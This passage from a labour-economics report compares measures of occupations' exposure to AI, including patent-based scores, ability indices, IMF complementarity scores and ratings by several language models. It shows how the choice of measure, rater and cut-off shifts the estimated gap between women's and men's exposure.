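| 2 | 27–29% | 64–66% |
| 3 | 21–23% | 50–53% |
| 4 | 19–23% | 44–46% |
| 5 | 36–39% | 34% |
| 6 | 45–48% | 36–38% |
| 7 | 42–44% | 31–32% |
| 8 | 51–53% | 37–39% |
| 9 | 43% | 25–26% |
| 10 (most exposed) | 36–39% | 25–26% |

On Webb's scores, women hold about three quarters of the least exposed jobs and a quarter of the most exposed ones. If each exposure group had the same number of workers, the average woman would be in group 4.5 and the average man in group 6.2, where higher groups are more exposed. On the ability-based index, the average woman would be in group 6.0 and the average man in group 5.2. Both comparisons cover the same countries and period, so nearly all of this reversal comes from the difference in scores.

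In the ability-based column, women's share also peaks before the top, in group 8, and falls in the two most exposed groups, where the OECD found executives and engineers. If the groups are again equal in size, counting only the top group as "highly exposed" would make women and men about equally exposed, with roughly 10% of each in that group. Counting the top half would make women more exposed, at about 61% compared with 44% of men.

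Exposure scores based on task ratings seldom produce such a reversal, and the largest reversals Murugan and colleagues found were in countries where many women work in agriculture. In these 16 European countries, where far fewer women farm, the reversal comes from Webb's patent scores.

### How far to trust the patents

Brookings defends Webb's method as a precise and objective guide to what AI can do or may soon do. This defense has some merit because patent titles are fixed text, while people's judgments of what AI can do vary. Patents also show where inventors have put money and effort, which may reveal a technology's direction before it reaches workplaces.

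Webb also tested the method on earlier technologies, such as software and industrial robots. Occupations that scored as highly exposed to them later lost jobs and pay. Ratings of future possibilities usually have weaker support than this, but a method that worked for robots could still fail for AI.

One weakness is the word matching. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) criticises the method for discarding many word pairs and ignoring the detail in patent abstracts, so some tasks score zero even though relevant patents exist. One such task is to install, calibrate or maintain sensors, mechanical controls and GPS-based vehicle guidance systems, which the paper pairs with a patent whose abstract describes a system for validating location data. Such errors could lower the scores of men's jobs as well as women's, so it isn't clear which way they bias the gap.

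*Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) also matched patents to occupations, but its scores had no correlation with Webb's AI scores. The researchers attribute this partly to definitions, since theirs covers a wide range of digital technologies and they chose patents by official classification codes, whereas Webb searched for words. They also combined task scores into occupation scores differently. Of their more than 300 narrower scores, those for AI and software didn't correlate strongly with Webb's either. Patent-based scores therefore depend on researchers' choices, as scores from raters do, and men might not score higher than women under choices different from Webb's.

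The most serious objection to using Webb's patent scores for generative AI is their age. Webb posted the paper in November 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Albanesi and colleagues give examples of the tasks covered by the patents Webb used, including predicting a patient's prognosis, detecting cancer, identifying damage and detecting fraud. Machine learning already handled such prediction and detection problems well in the 2010s. Some patents from that period covered language, but few inventors could have been patenting a general chatbot that drafts letters, summarises reports and writes code. The scores are therefore a poor measure of secretaries' exposure to generative AI in 2026.

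Webb's method doesn't depend on the older patents, so it could work better with newer ones. Until someone repeats the analysis with newer patents, the finding that men's jobs are more exposed applies mainly to an earlier generation of AI.

### Robots and the jobs that men hold

The gap also reverses when researchers apply the ability-based method to robots. Sartor and colleagues replaced the list of AI applications with 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects, moving over rough ground and planning a path. They drew these up with Google's Gemini model from 78 academic, industry and government documents. They then used a language model instead of the survey to rate how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 abilities. The model rated each pair 20 times, while playing roles such as a robotics engineer and an occupational therapist.

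The researchers sorted occupations into 20 groups by the percentage of women in them. Average robot exposure was 1.11 standard deviations above the mean in the group with the smallest share of women and 0.48 below it in the group with the largest. The rank correlation between an occupation's share of women and its robot exposure was −0.55. Sewing machine operators and hand sewers, many of whom are women, are exceptions, ranking second and third in exposure among the 774 occupations. University teachers and telemarketers rank at the bottom.

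The AI scores and the robot scores put job families in almost opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.93 across the 22 families.

| Job family | AI exposure (AIOE) | Robot exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 1.45 | −1.11 |
| Education and library | 1.02 | −1.45 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.82 | −0.24 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.12 | 0.06 |
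| Healthcare support | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| Transportation and material moving | −0.73 | 1.01 |
| Construction and extraction | −1.33 | 1.12 |

Nurses and health aides are close to average on both scales, while office workers are above average on one and below average on the other.

Sartor and colleagues call their scores an upper bound. The scores describe what robots could do if physical AI develops as its developers hope, ignoring cost, regulation and the limits of current machines. The researchers also checked the language model's ratings against a human survey, and they advise readers to trust the ranking of the scores more than their level. The comparison by sex counts each occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it. The index therefore supports the claim that robots would affect men's jobs more, but not any particular size of gap.

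It also shows that an ability-based method can produce a gap in either direction. The 52 abilities, the O\*NET ratings and the formula are the same as in the AIOE, and only the technology and the rater differ. The change of technology explains most of the reversal, since robots, unlike language models, move and lift things. A claim that AI will affect men's or women's jobs more is therefore incomplete unless it names the kind of AI.

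### Whether the measures contradict each other

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared three of the measures over 773 occupations. The AIOE correlated at 0.86 with Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 ratings, but Webb's scores were almost uncorrelated with either (0.03 with the AIOE and −0.03 with the GPT-4 ratings). If all three measured exposure to the same technology, Webb's scores should at least tend to rise with the other two.

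Rai then asked what the two similar measures have in common. Both follow an older and simpler distinction, between work done mainly with the mind and work done mainly with the hands:

| Correlation with | AIOE | GPT-4 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability a job needs | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Manual ability a job needs | −0.91 | −0.83 |
| How routine the job is | −0.33 | −0.30 |

Webb's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive ability.

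The AI applications behind the AIOE are also nearly interchangeable. A single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation among them, so the ranking of jobs changes little whether AI is improving at translation or at strategy games. An index for language models alone would therefore probably rank jobs much as the original does.

Rai concludes that the AIOE and the GPT-4 ratings mostly relabel cognitive work and capture little that is specific to AI. This is partly to be expected, because language models do cognitive work, and the GPT-4 ratings would be less trustworthy if they didn't correlate with cognitive ability. The criticism is stronger when researchers use the scores to explain what happens to jobs or pay, because cognitive jobs differ from manual ones in many ways besides their exposure to AI.

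Both measures mainly compare desk workers with manual workers. Women in rich countries hold many desk jobs, so neither measure is likely to make them look much less exposed than men. The measures differ in how they rank desk jobs against each other, especially clerks against engineers and managers. Their correlation of 0.86 means that they share about three quarters of their variation, which leaves room for disagreement about those rankings.

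That disagreement has a limited effect on the average gap. In Australia, clerical and administrative jobs employ almost a fifth of working women and roughly 8% of working men. If a new index raised the score of every clerical job by a full standard deviation and no others, women's average would rise by about 0.20 and men's by 0.08, widening the gap by 0.12 of a standard deviation. The share of women in a top exposure category could change much more, because many clerks would move above its threshold. The OECD's finding of rough equality is closer to the moderate average gaps from task ratings than headlines about women being "three times" as exposed suggest.

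Webb's scores mostly measure exposure to a different technology, and their word matching is patchy, so the finding that men's jobs are more exposed doesn't refute the finding that women's jobs are more exposed to chatbots. Cerquitelli finds that language-model exposure leans towards women's occupations and exposure to broader AI innovation towards men's, which fits this reading.

Of the measures described so far, task ratings are the best suited to generative AI, because the raters judged what a chatbot could do with a particular piece of work. The AIOE is a reasonable second choice. Some evidence for it comes from workers' judgments of whether language models' output on real tasks was good enough to use. Sartor and colleagues combined those judgments with the share of tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of the time to get the share of each job family's tasks that AI could complete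 acceptably without a person editing the result. That share ranged from 12% in construction to 52% in computing and mathematics, and its rank correlation with the AIOE across job families was 0.91.

The agreement is less independent than it looks because most of the difference between the families came from the first step, a kind of task rating in which a language model decided which tasks AI could speed up. Workers accepted between 49.8% and 69.0% of the output in every family, so acceptance explained little of that difference.

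The clearest disagreement was over legal work. The AIOE ranks it second of the 22 job families, but it came tenth on the share of tasks completed acceptably, because workers rejected about half of what the models produced. If the AIOE also overrates other professional work, it overrates many of the jobs that offset clerical work in the OECD's average, and women's relative exposure would be higher than the OECD found. But only 1.3 million of the Americans in the comparison do legal work, and the family includes paralegals as well as lawyers. The 41 models tested date from 2023 to 2025, and the later ones did better, so newer models may have narrowed the disagreement.

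## The case that high exposure need not mean job loss

A judge and an office clerk both spend much of the day reading and writing, so both score high on most measures of exposure to AI. But a court is unlikely to let a chatbot decide its cases, while a company may be glad to let one answer its letters. Some economists therefore argue that women's jobs could be more exposed than men's without being more likely to disappear. Whether this is true depends on how many of women's exposed jobs resemble the judge's rather than the clerk's.

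### The IMF's complementarity score

In *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) quantified this idea. They started from the AIOE, the ability-based index, and gave each occupation a second score for *complementarity*, based on features of the job that make AI more likely to support the worker than to replace them. O\*NET describes the conditions of each occupation under 57 headings, from public speaking to working at heights. The researchers chose 11 that seemed relevant, added the amount of training the job requires, and grouped them into six components.

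The table shows how this would work for a judge and a clerk. The component scores are invented, but the method is the IMF's.

| Component | What it covers | Judge | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussion, public speaking | 80 | 60 |
| Responsibility | For other workers' results, for people's health and safety | 55 | 45 |
| Physical conditions | Work outdoors, closeness to other people | 35 | 40 |
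| Criticality | Consequences of errors, freedom and frequency of decisions | 80 | 55 |
| Routine | Low automation so far, unstructured work | 70 | 60 |
| Skills | Education and training required | 100 | 40 |
| Average ÷ 100 (θ) | | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The average, θ, runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral surgeons, with a median of 0.58. The researchers then reduce each occupation's exposure according to how far its θ is above the minimum:

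**adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))**

If the judge and the clerk both have an exposure of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's adjusted exposure is 0.80 × (1 − 0.39) = 0.49 and the clerk's is 0.80 × (1 − 0.19) = 0.65. Pizzinelli and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a greater risk of replacement.

The correction is fairly mild. Even the score for oral surgeons, who have the highest θ, falls by only 47%. But the correction changes the order of the highly exposed jobs. On the original index, managers are about as exposed as clerical workers. After the correction, scores for managers and professionals fall, and clerical jobs have the highest scores of any broad group.

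To count people, the researchers used a simpler split, treating an occupation as highly exposed if it is above the median occupation on the AIOE and highly complementary if it is above the median on θ. Lawyers and judges are above both medians. Telemarketers are about as exposed as lawyers but have very little complementarity, because AI can easily describe products and record customers' details. About 30% of American workers are in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, roughly half of those in highly exposed jobs.

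### Women in both kinds of exposed job

Pizzinelli and colleagues applied the scores to surveys of workers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. Women were more likely than men to hold highly exposed jobs in every country except India, where many women work on farms. The shares were 68% of women and 51% of men in the United States, 52% and 32% in Brazil, and 24% and 28% in India. The American gap doesn't contradict the OECD's finding of rough equality on a similar index, because the OECD described overall exposure, while Pizzinelli and colleagues compared the shares of workers above a cut-off.

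Splitting exposed jobs by complementarity doesn't remove the gender gap, because women are more likely than men to hold exposed jobs of both high and low complementarity. In all six countries, a larger share of women than of men work in professional jobs, which rank second in complementarity. Men are generally more likely to be managers, who rank first, but there are far fewer managers than professionals. Women are also more likely to do clerical work, which combines high exposure with low complementarity, and this makes them more vulnerable in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil and South Africa.

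So some of women's additional exposure is in jobs where AI may help them, as the reassuring reading predicts, but the women who benefit, such as lawyers, would be different from those who risk losing work, such as payroll clerks. People near the top of the earnings distribution hold most of the jobs with high exposure and high complementarity, while highly exposed jobs with low complementarity are spread fairly evenly across the distribution.

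*A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues, 2025), a study of six economies by the same five researchers, again found that women were more likely than men to work in exposed occupations in most countries. Among women in jobs with a higher risk of substitution, the lowest paid moved more often into inactivity, meaning they neither had a job nor looked for one. The researchers suggest that AI could therefore pose a particular threat to low-paid women.

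This finding matters because complementarity scores don't measure what happens to people after they lose a job. A well-paid woman who moves straight to another employer may lose little, while a low-paid woman who stops working loses her whole wage. But people leave work for many reasons, including childcare and illness, so the moves show which women are already most likely to leave paid work, not that AI caused these women to leave.

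### Replacing workers or helping them, task by task

The IMF gives each occupation a single complementarity score, whereas Garg and colleagues used a language model to label each exposed task *substitution-only*, *augmentation-only* or, if either could happen, *balanced-both*. According to the model's explanations, software can build most of a routine staff roster once an employer has recorded everyone's availability and the rules. Software can also do engineering calculations, but someone has to approve them and take responsibility for mistakes, which limits how far it can replace the engineer. In clinical referrals, it can flag risks while a person makes the judgment. The model used the substitution label less often when its explanation mentioned trust, authority or legal liability, which are close to the features that the IMF's researchers picked by hand. This agreement is mildly encouraging,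 although the model may have learned these ideas from the researchers' own writing.

In every country, more tasks were labelled substitution-only than augmentation-only. Garg and colleagues then combined the labels with employment figures for occupations in 88 countries and industries in 72. Women were more exposed than men to substitution, mainly because more of them work in occupations where substitution-only tasks are common. Clerical work is mostly exposed to substitution, while professional, analytical and care work leans towards augmentation.

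This directly challenges the reassuring reading, which holds only if women's additional exposure comes mostly from jobs where AI would help. It also fits the IMF's results for clerical jobs, though the researchers used a different method and studied many more countries.

The substitution gap is the difference between women's and men's jobs in the share of *all* tasks that the model labelled substitution-only. If women's jobs are more exposed overall, they will tend to have a larger share of every kind of exposed task, including substitution-only ones. The gap therefore doesn't show that a woman's exposed tasks are more likely to be replaced than a man's.

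The comparison by industry also reverses in high-income economies, where men's industries are more exposed to substitution. One possible reason is that robots and other machinery account for about a quarter of exposed tasks in these economies, and men hold many of the jobs in manufacturing and transport. An industry average also gives a secretary at a building firm the same exposure as a builder. The comparison by occupation is the better guide for secretaries, and the gender gap it shows doesn't reverse.

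AI accounts for part of these scores. In low-income countries, rule-based software accounts for more than half of the exposed tasks, and AI is central to only about 35% of them. In high-income countries, AI is central to more than 70% of exposed tasks, so the results there are more informative about generative AI.

All the labels come from one language model. A second model agreed with it on whether a task was exposed at all in 75.1% of cases. Judging whether the technology would replace or assist the worker is harder, and the models could well disagree about it more often. For the balanced-both tasks, about half of the exposed tasks, employers' decisions will matter more than anything in the job description.

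### Who could adapt to losing a job

Even if AI displaces workers, some will recover more easily than others. Using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 37.1 million Americans work in the most exposed quarter of jobs. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations where workers have an above-average capacity to adapt to job loss. Another 6.1 million are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for this capacity, and 86% of them are women.

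The method is in the underlying paper, Manning and Aguirre (2026), *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* They scored 356 occupations on four characteristics:

1. *Savings.* They used the typical worker's wealth, minus unsecured debt and leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses, which are hard to spend quickly.
2. *Transferable skills.* They compared each occupation's skills with those of every other occupation, giving more weight to occupations that are large or that government forecasters expect to grow.
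3. *Location.* They measured how densely employed the areas are where the occupation's workers live, since it is easier to find a new job in a large city.
4. *Age.* They used the share of workers aged 55 or over, which counts against the occupation. One study they cite found that Americans aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs around the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44.

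They put the four on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights and converted the average into a percentile. Secretaries score 14, which means the average secretary has more capacity to adapt than 14% of American workers.

| Occupation | Exposure | Capacity percentile | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
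| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

Office clerks and financial analysts have the same exposure score but are at nearly opposite ends of the capacity scale. Across all occupations, exposure and capacity have a correlation of 0.50. Most of this comes from savings, which correlate most strongly with exposure (0.59), because exposed professionals tend to be well off. Savings help people pay their bills while they look for work, but Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that most studies find savings have little effect on pay in the next job. The capacity index may therefore overstate how well professionals would recover.

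### What the 86% shows

Only ten occupations are in both the bottom quarter for capacity and the top quarter for exposure. Three of them (office clerks, general secretaries and medical secretaries) account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million workers. The 86% figure therefore mostly reflects who does secretarial and clerical work in the United States.

Manning and Aguirre scored occupations, so a man and a woman who are both secretaries get the same score for adaptive capacity. The figure therefore doesn't show that women are worse at adapting than men. Mark Muro of Brookings, one of the researchers, told CBS News that it was about "what women do in the economy rather than what they are". If female secretaries have less in savings than male ones, or more trouble moving to another city, the index doesn't capture it.

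Women make up 86% of the 6.1 million workers in this position, or about 5.2 million. If women are 47% of the workforce, that is about 8% of working women, compared with about 1% of working men. Women are much more likely than men to be in this position, but most are in neither group of concern, and many hold exposed jobs with good prospects.

A separate count gives a similar result. In *AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers*, Goldman, Coan and Gallagher Robbins (2026) found that women held 83% of the jobs in the 15 highly exposed occupations with the lowest capacity, a slightly wider group that includes receptionists. Women were at least half of the workers in all of them except property appraisers. Because the group comes from Manning and Aguirre's list, the count confirms that women hold most of these jobs but doesn't test whether the list is right.

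The number of workers is much less certain than the share of women. Another version of Manning and Aguirre's paper covers 300 occupations and finds only 3.3 million workers with high exposure and low capacity, a little over half of the 6.1 million. Cut-offs can easily cause such a difference. Office clerks count as low capacity because they score 22, just under the limit of 25. If a different choice of data had moved them to 26, the total would have fallen from 6.1 million to 3.6 million. Both versions support the main finding that these are mostly clerical and administrative workers.

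Manning and Aguirre call workers "vulnerable" if losing their jobs would be costly for them, and they state that they are not predicting these workers will lose their jobs. Their index also works best when job losses are isolated. Office clerk jobs probably look like a good destination for secretaries because the skills are similar, but if AI reduces demand for secretaries, it may also reduce demand for office clerks. In that case, transferable skills would help secretaries much less than their score suggests.

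### Complementarity depends on judgments too

The reassuring view relies on scores based on 11 working conditions, which Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge they chose using their own judgment. Their results held up fairly well when they dropped one component at a time and when they tried another formula. Those tests can show that the components are not redundant, but not that they protect jobs.

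Some of the components are easier to defend than others. People will probably want a human to answer for a wrong diagnosis or an unjust verdict, but the case for counting education is weaker. The researchers reason that occupations with long training can add AI skills to their courses, though they concede that this applies mainly to future workers. In the example of the judge and the clerk, the skills component accounts for half of the difference in θ. If employers don't care how long a worker trained, the judge's advantage shrinks.

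Complementarity may also protect jobs less as people come to trust AI, so the researchers added a weight to their formula that can reduce its effect. At full weight, the judge's adjusted exposure is 0.49 and the clerk's is 0.65, a gap of 0.16. At half weight, the scores are 0.64 and 0.72, a gap of 0.08. At zero, the two are equally exposed again. Nobody knows what the weight should be, and it could differ between countries and fall over time. If it falls, professional women would be less protected than the IMF's scores suggest.

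AI can also augment every worker in an office and still reduce the number the office needs, as in the call centre with a fixed number of calls. Growing demand may not prevent this. Suppose ten people handle insurance claims, and AI lets each handle 50% more. If claims grow by 20%, the office needs 10 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 8 people. All ten would keep their jobs only if claims grew by at least 50%. An occupation can therefore have high complementarity on the IMF's scale and still lose jobs, because θ describes the work without accounting for demand.

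The economist Dimitris Papanikolaou, who commented on an earlier draft of Manning and Aguirre's paper, adds that it matters how AI's effects are spread across a job. *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (Papanikolaou, 2025) contrasts telephone operators with economists who get a tool for filing expenses. Automatic switching took over the operators' whole job, so they had no other tasks to turn to. The economists can put the time they save into research, so demand for them may even rise. Secretaries are probably somewhere between the two, but closer to the operators than judges or nurses are, since GPT-4 rated every task of legal secretaries as exposed once other software was available.

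Even rising demand for an occupation may not help the people already in it. Papanikolaou describes a study of American workers between 1980 and 2010, in which technologies that supported non-routine work increased employment in the affected occupations. Newcomers earned more, but existing workers earned slightly less on average. Earnings fell most for older workers and for those who earned more than their peers, and much of the decline came from people losing their jobs and taking a large pay cut. A payroll manager with 25 years' experience of one system might lose earnings in the same way, even if companies hire more payroll managers who know how to work with AI.

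## How far the gap depends on who rates the tasks and where the line is drawn

According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, the vast majority of well-known studies of AI and jobs rely on one set of scores produced by GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed. When researchers later gave newer models the same instructions, GPT-5 rated them just over 50% exposed and Anthropic's Claude rated them 80%. The gap between women's and men's exposure may therefore also depend on which model does the rating.

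### One rubric and four models

The economists' scores come from *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* by Yin, Vu and Persico (2026). They gave GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 the same rubric and O\*NET tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had given GPT-4, then compared the new ratings with GPT-4's. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between raters was as low as 57%.

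Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model judged 14% of the average job's tasks to be exposed, while another judged 51%. The share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin instead presents 14% and 51% as the shares of occupations with "high direct exposure", but the Northwestern paper's abstract describes a difference in averages.

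The choice of rater also affected what the scores seemed to predict. When Yin and colleagues compared American counties, one model's scores produced a statistically significant negative estimate, and another's produced a positive estimate that was not significant. When they compared individual workers, the size of the estimate varied by a factor of 2.4.

The models' ratings differed most for white-collar jobs. Claude rated AI as highly capable of managing and supervising people, and gave high exposure scores to a wide range of managers, from chief executives to factory supervisors. Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. This difference has a fairly small effect on the gender gap, even though most managers are men.

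Raters' scores for clerical work affect the gap more than their scores for managers, because the shares of working women and men differ more in clerical jobs. Employment figures published in 2023 by the Kenan Institute, a research institute at the University of North Carolina, imply that about 11% of working women and 14% of working men in the United States were managers. If one rater scores every manager 0.50 higher than another rater does, and they agree about everyone else, men's average rises by 0.071 and women's by 0.055, so the gap falls by only 0.016. Office and administrative jobs employed about 16% of working women and 5% of working men, so the same disagreement about office workers would widen the gap by 0.051, about three times as much.

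### Nine models and British jobs

*Nine Raters, One Index*, a study by British researchers, used more raters and a different method. It paired each of 44 work activities, such as writing long documents or carrying heavy objects, with each of 25 broad groups of occupations, making 1,100 pairs. Nine models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai rated every pair. The models estimated how likely each exposure label was instead of choosing one. A time saving of 25% was enough to count as exposure, whereas the 2023 rubric requires 50%.

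The researchers then weighted the ratings using a survey of 5,784 British workers, who said how important each activity was in their own jobs. Two people in the same occupation can therefore have different scores, whereas the usual method gives them the same one.

The models mostly ranked work similarly by exposure, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between pairs of models and a median of 0.81. But average exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 across models, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. This can happen because a model that scores every job 0.15 lower than another ranks the jobs identically but puts far fewer of them above 0.5.

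The researchers also tested what makes ratings change. They measured consistency on a scale where 1 means that two ratings order the pairs of activity and occupation identically:

- Running the same model again gave 0.96 for one of Google's models and 0.89 for one of OpenAI's.
- Changing the wording of the instructions gave 0.85.
- Switching between versions of Google's models gave 0.75, about the same as switching between companies (0.76).

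Updating an index with a newer model from the same company may change the ranking as much as switching to a competitor's model.

Yin told Northwestern that the models' rankings of the jobs at risk "barely correlate", which seems to conflict with correlations of 0.74 or more. One likely reason is the form of the question. When the British researchers gave one of their models the original 2023 rubric, which allows only one label per task, its ranking correlated at only 0.57 with the one it produced under their own instructions. Scores with only three possible values create many ties, and a task near the border between two labels can jump from 0 to 0.5. Also, one study rated thousands of specific tasks, which leave more room for disagreement than the 44 broad activities rated in the other. The ranking of desk jobs relative to manual jobs is probably stable, but the ranking among desk jobs is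 probably much less so.

### The gap recalculated for each rater

The British study also recalculated the gender gap for each of the nine models. Women's average position in the exposure ranking was 0.04 percentile points above men's, which is effectively zero. The difference was no more than two points in either direction for any model. By comparison, graduates were 25 points above people whose highest qualification was from secondary school.

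This result is surprising for a measure based on task ratings, since most such measures show women's jobs as more exposed. The choice of model can't explain the difference, because all nine models produced about the same result.

The design of the index probably explains some of it. The 44 activities account for about a third of British working time, but only 29% in administrative and secretarial jobs. A secretary who spends the morning turning dictated notes into letters may give the same answer about writing short documents as a manager who writes a few emails. Such broad activities could miss much of what makes clerical work so exposed in O\*NET's longer lists. The three highest-ranked occupations in the British index are research and development managers, IT professionals and media professionals, and men hold many of the IT jobs. As in the OECD's results, men and women could also have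 equal averages even if a larger share of women than of men falls in one part of the ranking.

No one seems to have published the same rater-by-rater calculation for the O\*NET scores behind most American estimates, so the British result is the best available evidence. It suggests that the gap depends less on which model rates the tasks than on which tasks it rates and how finely researchers divide occupations.

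### How much credit to give software that needs building

Mouchel and colleagues examined how much it matters what weight is given to tasks whose exposure depends on additional software. They had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from six developers rate all of O\*NET's occupation-task pairs. They then varied the weight from 0, which ignores these tasks, to 1, which counts them as fully exposed.

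With GPT-4's 2023 ratings, 5.5 million American workers were in occupations scoring above 0.5 at a weight of 0, 36.2 million at the usual weight of 0.5, and 74.1 million at a weight of 1. With a simple average of the seven newer models' ratings, the numbers were higher at the first two weights (13.9 million and 39.0 million) and lower at a weight of 1 (48.7 million).

The older ratings are more sensitive because GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in the integration-dependent group, which here includes tasks that need image processing. The seven models put 12% to 24% there, but six of them labelled more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did. Mouchel and colleagues had given the seven models recent news and research about AI and details of working conditions, and told them to base each label on the part of the task that takes the most time. Without this material, the models put 69.0 million workers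 above 0.5 at the usual weight, compared with 39.0 million with it.

An invented example shows how the weight given to integration-dependent tasks could affect the gender gap. A clerk spends 35% of the time on directly exposed tasks and 50% on integration-dependent tasks, such as updating records. A manager spends 40% on directly exposed tasks, 15% on integration-dependent tasks and the rest in meetings. Clerks make up 30% of working women and 10% of working men, while managers make up 20% of women and 40% of men. Everyone else has a job with no exposure.

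| Weight | Clerk's score | Manager's score | Gap in averages | Women above 0.5 | Men above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.010 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.475 | +0.025 | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.55 | +0.060 | 50% | 50% |

At a weight of 0, men are slightly more exposed on average and nobody is highly exposed. At 0.5, women are three times as likely as men to be highly exposed. At 1, the gap in average exposure is widest, but equal shares of women and men are highly exposed because the managers have now passed the cut-off too. These results differ only because the weight changes, so they would differ even if every rater agreed on the label of every task.

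When the weight is low, it also affects the ranking of occupations. Mouchel and colleagues compared GPT-4's ranking with one from a version of their own index adjusted to match observed use of Claude. The rank correlation was 0.92 at weights of 0.5 and above, 0.86 at 0.25 and only 0.54 at 0. Raters agree about what AI could do with suitable software, but much less about what a chatbot can do alone. Agreement on this was also weaker in the original comparison of humans with GPT-4.

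Although Mouchel and colleagues regard the weight as a value judgment, the British researchers tried to estimate it by finding the weight that best fitted workers' reports of using AI. For eight of the nine models, the estimates ran from about −0.1 to 0.7 and averaged about a third. The ninth estimate was above 2, which makes little sense. With a weight of a third, the clerk in the example would still score higher than the manager (0.52 to 0.45), but the gap in averages would be about half as large as with the usual weight. The evidence for a third is weak, though, because scores with a weight of 0.5 predicted reported AI use almost equally well.

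In the version of the 2026 rubric adjusted to Claude usage, office and administrative support had one of the largest drops from the 2023 scores, along with healthcare practitioners and protective services such as policing. Women hold 72% of the office jobs and 76% of the healthcare ones in the Kenan Institute's figures, so these adjusted scores would probably show a narrower gender gap than GPT-4's. Mouchel and colleagues break their results down by wage rather than gender, and find that the highest-paid fifth of workers kept most of its exposure while the lowest-paid fifth lost half.

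The exposure score for court reporters, who transcribe hearings, fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. More than 80% of American paralegals are women.

### Where the line is drawn

One line researchers draw is the time AI must save before a task counts as exposed. The British researchers tested this by raising the threshold from 25% to 50% for one model. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4% because the scores were closer together, although average exposure hardly changed (0.38 and 0.39). The ranking of workers also stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

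The other line is the score at which a job counts as highly exposed. In 2023, the Kenan Institute reported that about eight in ten American women and six in ten men worked in highly exposed occupations. It used Goldman Sachs estimates of the share of tasks that generative AI could automate in each broad group of occupations, and counted a group as highly exposed if the share was above 25%. Fifteen groups qualified. Office and administrative support had the highest share, at 46%, while healthcare support and the arts were just above the cutoff, at 26%.

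The institute also published the number of women and men in each group, which makes it possible to move the line and count again:

| Share of tasks needed to count as highly exposed | Women | Men | Difference | Women's share ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 25% (as published) | 79.5% | 57.7% | 21.7 points | 1.4 |
| More than 30% | 48.9% | 40.0% | 8.9 points | 1.2 |
| At least 35% | 25.6% | 15.9% | 9.7 points | 1.6 |
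| More than 40% | 16.9% | 6.4% | 10.5 points | 2.6 |

Raising the line for high exposure from 25% to 30% excludes teachers, healthcare practitioners and healthcare support workers, who together make up a quarter of working women but only 7% of working men. Much of the published gap therefore came from calling nurses and teachers highly exposed on scores of 27% or 28%. As the line rises above 30%, the difference between women's and men's shares stays at about ten percentage points, but both shares shrink, so the ratio of women's share to men's more than doubles.

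The same arithmetic helps explain why published estimates sound so different:

| Estimate | What counts as highly exposed | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States | Top quarter of occupations | 21% | 17% | 1.2 |
| IMF researchers, United States | Above the median occupation | 68% | 51% | 1.3 |
| Kenan Institute, United States | More than 25% of tasks | 79% | 58% | 1.4 |
| ILO, worldwide | Top band | 4.7% | 2.4% | 2.0 |
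| ILO, high-income countries | Top band | 9.6% | 3.5% | 2.7 |

These estimates differ in their scores, countries, years and cut-offs, so the table can't isolate the effect of the cut-off. But the last ratio is close to the 2.6 that the Kenan Institute's figures give with a cut-off of 40%. A small top category consists mostly of clerical jobs, and most clerks are women. The ratio need not rise with the cut-off on every index, since women's share falls in the top groups of the ability-based index that Albanesi and colleagues applied to Europe.

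A ratio alone can therefore mislead. "Nearly three times as likely" and "six percentage points more likely" both describe the ILO's figures for high-income countries, but the first sounds much worse. Readers need the shares for women and men, and the exposure cut-off, to interpret such a claim.

The Kenan Institute acknowledged that its groups were also very broad. Women hold 53% of legal jobs but 83% of paralegal jobs, and the institute expected AI to affect paralegals more than other legal workers.

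### Errors that every rater makes

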